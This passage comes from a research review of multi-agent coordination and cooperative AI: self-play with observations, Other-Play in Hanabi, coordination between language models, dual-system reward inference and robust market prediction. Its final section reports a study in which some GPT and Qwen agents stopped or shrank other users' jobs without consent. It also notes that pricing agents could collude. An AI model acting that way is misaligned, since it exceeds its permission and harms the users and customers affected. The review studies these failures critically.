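- **Traffic.** Ten agents crossed a grid to reach their goals, losing points for collisions. Separate training runs produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough for OSP to find the right one. Imitation alone could not produce a good driver from so little data.
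- **Language.** A speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and could send a listener any of 20 symbols. Assigning a different symbol to each landmark gives 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. Imitation was enough for the speaker, which only had to learn three symbols. It failed badly for the listener, which also had to learn how to move, while OSP succeeded with relatively few observations.
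- **Stag Hunt.** Ordinary self-play never found joint hunting in any run. To create partners that hunted, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained them with different rewards. With a moderate number of observations of these hunters, OSP often learned to hunt in the original game, and imitation alone again did poorly.

In the Stag Hunt, the observations led the agent to a better equilibrium that it would not have found through self-play alone. But the groups in all three experiments consisted of trained agents, so the results do not show that OSP can learn the conventions of people, who may not be in equilibrium.

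OSP also requires a record of the situation in which each action took place. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, reduced this requirement by adding recordings of actions alone. For example, a visitor to England can see that cars keep left without knowing what each driver saw or intended. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the agent's actions from the group's, and the agent learns to make them indistinguishable. This worked with as few as two complete observations of situation and action, but the recordings have to be representative, or they will push the agent towards the wrong convention.

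### Other-Play

In zero-shot coordination, agents train separately and have to work together the first time they meet, with no earlier observations of each other. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), which Peysakhovich co-wrote, illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and are paid only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but a stranger can't know which, so two strangers choosing among them match one time in nine and average 0.11. They do better by pulling the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one that stands out.

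Other-Play trains agents to make this kind of choice. It needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways to relabel the game without changing anything important, such as swapping two levers that give the same reward. It randomly relabels each training game for each agent. Conventions that depend on arbitrary labels then stop working, so the agents learn to rely on features that any partner can recognize.

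Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, so they must give each other hints about which cards to play. The colors are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffled them. The researchers also tried an extra training task in which agents predicted whether their cards were playable.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
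|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents had developed private conventions. One agent used a hint about a color to tell its partner to discard its first card, but another agent took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Other-Play removed most of this problem and barely lowered the agents' scores with their own partners.

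Other-Play also helped agents play with people, though the test was small. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with the best Other-Play agent, well above the 9.15 they averaged with a leading self-play agent. Each deck was used once with each agent, and the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, with two ties.

Hu and colleagues also offered a proof that Other-Play is the best method when designers can agree on a training method but not on labels. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed that the proof assumes a single best solution, and gave a game with two.

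In that game, two players each pull one of two identical levers, see what the other did, and then play once more. They gain a point each time they match and lose one each time they don't. Whether they match in the first round is luck. If they do, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Each plan averages half a point over the whole game and is optimal by Other-Play's standard. But if one player repeats after a match and the other switches, they are certain to mismatch in the second round, and their average falls to minus half a point. Other-Play may train one agent to repeat and another to switch.

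Treutlein and colleagues proved that a shared rule for choosing between equally good solutions makes the method optimal. However, the rule can be arbitrary, and agreeing on one in advance is much like agreeing on which lever to pull. They concluded that the formal problem was the wrong one. They argued that designers should be able to share general ideas but not details such as code or random seeds, though they could not precisely define the boundary between the two.

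### Coordination with unfamiliar partners in 2025 and 2026

Agents trained separately with the same method can now coordinate almost perfectly in Hanabi. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents during training for keeping their choices random, which discourages arbitrary conventions. After training, each agent took its most probable action. In two-player games, the agents averaged 24.45 with separately trained partners, compared with 15.45 when the reward for randomness was small. Unlike Other-Play, this method doesn't need a list of symmetries. The method fails in games where a good plan only works if the partner acts reliably, because too much randomness during training makes such plans score poorly.

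Playing with people is harder. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stand-ins for human Hanabi players from more than 100,000 two-player games and gave other researchers only 1,858 of those games to learn from. These are some of the average scores with the stand-ins:

| Method | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
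| Best reply to an imitation of people | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
| Self-play kept close to an imitation of people | 1,858 | 12.76 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.12 |

Off-belief learning, the most successful method, trains agents in levels. A first-level agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they had been random, so it takes hints almost literally. An agent at each later level interprets them as if an agent one level below had made them, so it infers more from hints. The agent tested here was at the fourth level. Self-play kept close to human play takes a similar approach to OSP. As in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, it did far better than imitation alone, but it clearly lost to a method that used no human data. The stand-ins were also trained with self-play kept close to human play, but on the full set of games, and averaged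 22.76 with each other. The idea behind OSP therefore seems sound, but a small sample of human play has not been enough in a game this complex.

An agent that took hints only literally would miss much of what people convey. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often the cards people played in Hanabi would be expected to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than expected, so their choice of hints must have carried extra information. Pairs of simulated rule-based agents failed 0.6 points more often than expected. The human games came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players may rely on conventions less. Still, a good score with other AI agents is weak evidence that an agent can play with people.

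Language models have extensive knowledge of human conventions, but this can mislead them when no convention exists. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested them on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can switch on a light without losing points, but the players have not agreed on what it means. The first player can instead give up 5 points to reveal the animal, which guarantees a total of 5.

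Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat, but GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each treated its own reading as the usual one. More capable models and longer reasoning did not reliably help. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 to reveal the animal more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol revealed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to reveal the animal consistently. This is close to what Treutlein and colleagues proposed, since the designers share a general principle rather than a code. But in a ten-round version, where the players had time to work out a signal together, the instruction made them keep paying for the safe option. Hayler and colleagues suggest studying agents that learn from a few demonstrations of successful coordination, the problem OSP was designed to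 solve.

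## From simulated games to people, markets and deployed AI agents

The designers of Coins and Fishery wrote the rewards themselves, so they could train an agent on its partner's rewards as well as its own. Nobody can look up a real person's rewards, so an assistant has to infer them from what the person does. A company has to do the same to predict how its customers would react to new rules. Peysakhovich published work on both problems in 2019.

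The usual tool is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the rewards that would make someone's observed behavior close to optimal. It normally assumes that people plan well and discount the future at a constant rate. People violate that assumption when they resolve to start a diet tomorrow and then put it off again the next day.

### A person with two systems

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, used a model from psychology in which behavior results from a fast, automatic system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2. The running example is a dieter choosing a snack, with these rewards:

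| | Donut | Kale smoothie |
|---|---|---|
| **System 1** | 1 | 0 |
| **System 2** | −1 | 1 |

The dieter picks the snack with the highest value of:

system 2's reward − control cost × (system 1's reward from its favorite − system 1's reward from this snack)

The control cost measures how hard it is to overrule system 1. The donut is worth −1 and the kale is worth 1 minus the control cost, so the dieter picks kale if the control cost is at most 2.

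Suppose the dieter instead chooses today what to eat tomorrow. System 2 discounts tomorrow's rewards slightly, multiplying them by 0.99, while system 1 multiplies them by 0.6. Giving up the donut is therefore easier in advance, and the dieter chooses kale if the control cost is at most 2 × 0.99 / 0.6 = 3.3. A person with a control cost of 3 eats the donut today but commits to kale for tomorrow. The commitment has to remove tomorrow's choice, because a person who merely has kale in the fridge will still prefer the donut when the time comes.

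For longer plans, the model must also specify what system 1 "expects" to happen later. Suppose a dieter is two steps from a donut and will turn away at the second step anyway. In what Peysakhovich calls the sophisticated version, turning away at the first step adds no cost. The naive version calculates the cost as if the dieter were still going to eat the donut, so turning away at the first step has a cost too.

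The naive and sophisticated versions predict different behavior. Peysakhovich simulated a person walking across a grid that held a donut and a kale smoothie, with a control cost of 5. The person took a detour in both versions, because this person eats the donut if it is close enough. The sophisticated walker passed exactly one step away from the donut, while the naive walker kept well away from it.

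### What the standard method infers

Peysakhovich then tried to infer the rewards from the walks. The data included 50 walks from every starting square, and each method received the true discount rates, so a lack of information could not explain a failure.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred that the person liked donuts, because people who started close to the donut ate it and a rational planner would do that only for a reward. An assistant using this result would offer the dieter a donut, even though offering nothing would be better by system 2's standard. A method built on the correct version of the dual-system model inferred that only system 1 liked donuts.

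The sophisticated method still ranked the preferences correctly when the walkers were naive, but the naive method made the same kind of mistake as the standard one when the walkers were sophisticated. This suggests that the sophisticated method is the safer choice, though the evidence comes from one small grid. It is unclear which version of the model describes real people, but Peysakhovich finds the naive one more psychologically plausible. The walkers were also simulated from the model itself, so the experiment shows that the method can recover rewards when the model is true, but not whether it would work on actual dieters.

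Calling the standard answer a mistake also requires a value judgment. Peysakhovich writes that the model gives a clear measure of whether an intervention helps someone, provided that system 2's rewards are the person's true welfare. Behavior alone cannot establish that they are. A dieter with a control cost of 3 makes the same choice today as someone with no inner conflict who values the donut at 2 and the kale at 1. Choices about tomorrow can reveal that the dieter has two discount rates, but not which system's rewards ought to count.

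The premise looks especially doubtful for cooperation, where Peysakhovich proposes extending the model. Under the social heuristics hypothesis, the generous impulse comes from system 1, so an assistant that equated system 2's goals with true welfare would help people suppress their kindness. The model might be more useful for detecting inner conflict, which would give the assistant a reason to ask the person.

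### Predicting what people will do under new rules

Market designers have to make such inferences about many people at once. An auctioneer might want to know how much a different type of auction would earn, but can't rely on the old bids alone, because bidders will bid differently under the new rules. Economists usually assume that the old bids were in equilibrium, work out how much each bidder must have valued the item, and calculate the equilibrium under the new rules. This gives a single prediction, which depends on bidders making no mistakes, the model being exactly right, and the data having only one explanation.

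*Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019) replaced the single prediction with a range. The method considers combinations of preferences and future behavior in which no participant's regret, the amount they could have gained by acting differently, exceeds a small limit, ε, under either the old rules or the new ones. It then looks for the combinations with the best and worst outcomes. The range reflects doubt about the model, so it does not vanish as the data grow, as a statistical margin of error would.

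In the main test, two bidders valued an item at random amounts between 0 and 1. The higher bidder won and paid their own bid, so in equilibrium each bid half their value. The researchers used 1,000 such bids to predict revenue in other auctions, including one where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Even an ε of 0.01 produced a wide range, although that is only 3% of the winner's average gain of one third. (The paper puts the gain at 0.25 and the share at 4%.)

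This happens because underbidding can reduce revenue by much more than it costs the bidder. A bidder who bids too low by an amount Δ loses out only when the rival's bid falls in that gap, and even then the loss is small, so the average regret is Δ²/2. But if everyone bids too low by Δ, revenue falls by about Δ. An ε of 0.01 allows a Δ of √0.02, or about 0.14, while expected revenue in the second-price auction is 0.33. Errors in the inferred values can lower the predicted revenue by a similar amount again.

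The school choice test had three students and three schools with one place each. All the students valued school A at 5, school B at 4 and school C at 0. The Boston mechanism gives as many students as possible their first choice, then as many as possible their second. If everyone ranks the schools honestly, each student has an equal chance of each school, for an expected value of 3. A student who ranks B first while the others rank A first is certain to get B, worth 4. Some students therefore rank B first, and an analyst cannot tell whether they are being strategic or really prefer it.

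The researchers asked what would happen if the schools switched to letting students choose in a random order, which removes any reason to lie. The predictions ranged from more honesty to no change, since the students might have been honest already. They also leaned towards a loss of welfare, although no loss was possible with these students because the three places are worth 9 in total whoever gets them. Predictions for the opposite switch were more definite, with less honesty in every case and no change in welfare.

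Rules that reward honesty do not always produce informative data. In the third test, groups of 11 people chose a point between 0 and 1, and each person wanted it near their own ideal. If the group takes the average of everyone's reports, people exaggerate. With ideals spread evenly, almost everyone below 0.45 would report 0 and almost everyone above 0.55 would report 1, which hides how extreme their views are. Honesty is the best strategy if the group takes the median, or if it takes the average but charges people for the effect of their report on others. Yet these two rules gave very different ranges. Under the median rule, a false report from someone with extreme views rarely changes the result, so that person loses little by it and the analyst cannot rule it out. When the group takes the average with a charge, any false report also changes what the person pays.

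Finding the exact range is NP-hard, even with two observations that each have only one possible explanation, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Peysakhovich and colleagues therefore used an approximation in which simulated participants repeatedly choose, from their low-regret options, the one that makes the outcome worst (or best) given the others' choices so far. The researchers did not prove that this process always settles. When it does, the result is a valid scenario, but a more extreme one may exist, so the true worst case can be worse than the reported one. This is a weakness in a method meant to guard against overconfidence.

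The method also assumes that people lose little from their mistakes. The dieter who eats the donut loses 2 units by system 2's standard, far more than a small ε would allow. The researchers acknowledge that real mistakes can be systematic and cause large losses, and suggest adding models from behavioral economics.

### Influence on cooperative AI

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out a research agenda for helping people and machines improve their joint welfare. They grouped the necessary abilities under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They also argued that machine learning had concentrated too much on games such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They estimated that 10–15% of machine learning papers' citations to multi-agent work were to research on such games, compared with 2% for economics papers.

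Peysakhovich's work fits this agenda well. The dual-system model is about understanding people, amTFT is a form of conditional commitment, and the method for predicting responses to new rules could help in designing institutions. But the documented influence is narrower. Dafoe and colleagues cite Other-Play, the 2014 paper on social heuristics, and a 2016 paper that Peysakhovich co-wrote on how agents develop a shared language. They use the 2014 paper as evidence that people may contribute more under time pressure, a finding that the 2017 replication had already put in doubt. They do not cite the papers on amTFT, CCC or OSP. They describe tit-for-tat as nice, forgiving, provocable and clear, which is almost the list of goals in Peysakhovich's 2017 talk, but both lists draw on Robert Axelrod, whom they credit and whose tournaments made the strategy famous.

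Their agenda also covers the dangers of cooperation, including collusion between pricing algorithms. If two sellers used amTFT agents trained on the sum of their profits, the agents could learn to keep prices high and punish each other for price cuts, because the training doesn't account for customers' losses.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, approached the field through game theory. In one of their examples, two AI agents jointly provide a service that is only as good as the weaker of their contributions. Each agent values the overall quality but gets a small bonus for contributing slightly less than the other. If both choose quality 7, they get 9 each. If one drops to 6, it gets 10 and its partner gets 6. Each agent has the same incentive to undercut the other at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is quality 0, where each gets 2. Agents whose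 goals almost perfectly match what people want can therefore produce a terrible result together.

Prosocial rewards would only partly help here. An agent that weighed both rewards equally would have no reason to drop from 7 to 6, because that lowers the agents' total from 18 to 16. But low quality would also remain stable, for the same reason as in the weak-link game, so there would be two kinds of equilibrium, as in a Stag Hunt. Choosing between them is the problem of equilibrium selection, which Conitzer and Oesterheld call important and understudied. They cite neither Peysakhovich nor Lerer, and refer to LOLA and a successor for methods that learn better equilibria.

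They also discuss strategies that people could not use. A program that can read its opponent's code might cooperate 1% of the time and otherwise simulate the opponent and copy its move. Two such programs always end up cooperating, because one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates. Neither program's owner can gain by switching to a different one. amTFT and CCC don't need to see the partner's code, but they must risk some losses while they gather evidence.

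Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, proposed gradual tit-for-tat, which is closer to Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents. It estimates how cooperative a partner is and roughly matches that level, whereas amTFT and CCC switch between full cooperation and full defection. The estimate can come from the partner's actions, as in amTFT, or from the agent's own rewards, as in CCC. The resemblance is close, but tit-for-tat is used throughout the field, so the resemblance does not establish that Baumann drew on their work.

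This research's influence is easiest to document in technical work that builds directly on its methods. For example, Le Gléau and colleagues and Stastny and colleagues developed versions of amTFT, and Tucker and colleagues followed up on OSP.

### Language-model agents with competing users

Companies now deploy language models that act for individual users, and those agents encounter each other when they use shared budgets and calendars. Researchers have tested such agents in social dilemmas, such as whether they can use a common resource sustainably, but most of this research measures points scored in a game. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured whether the users got what they needed.

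They compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator acting for everyone. In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a shared token budget. In a typical case, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. In another, programmers' agents competed for the machines that test code before a release. In a third, patients' agents tried to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. These are the results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could send each other messages:

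| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research jobs** (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **Code release** (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **Clinic** (urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked) | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as the teams did.

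Little of this behavior resembles defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the research environment, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents were more aggressive, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group can score well even when its agents do things that the affected users would object to.

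Letting agents communicate did not reliably help either. In the research environment, teams without messages reached only 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without messages and 69.5% with them. In the group bookings, the special request had almost always been sent before an agent paid, but the paying agent had received it in only 47–67% of runs.

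A coordinator sees every request and makes the decisions, so its advantage may come from better information as much as from the absence of competing loyalties. Changes to the teams help separate these explanations. Stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's clinic success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's rate, even though each patient still had a separate agent. In the research environment, adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value put teams of 4 and 8 ahead of the coordinator, but not teams of 16.

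These failures would be hard for amTFT or CCC to handle. A CCC agent attributes low rewards to an uncooperative partner, so it might respond to an unread message or an idle teammate by defecting, which would make the outcome worse. Paliskara and colleagues suggest training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. This is close to prosocial rewards, although they cite nothing by Peysakhovich or Lerer. Simpler measures also helped. When the researchers reran failed group bookings with Opus 5, the team honored the request 45.5% of the time. When the software also blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, the rate rose to 73.1%, with no change to the agents' training.
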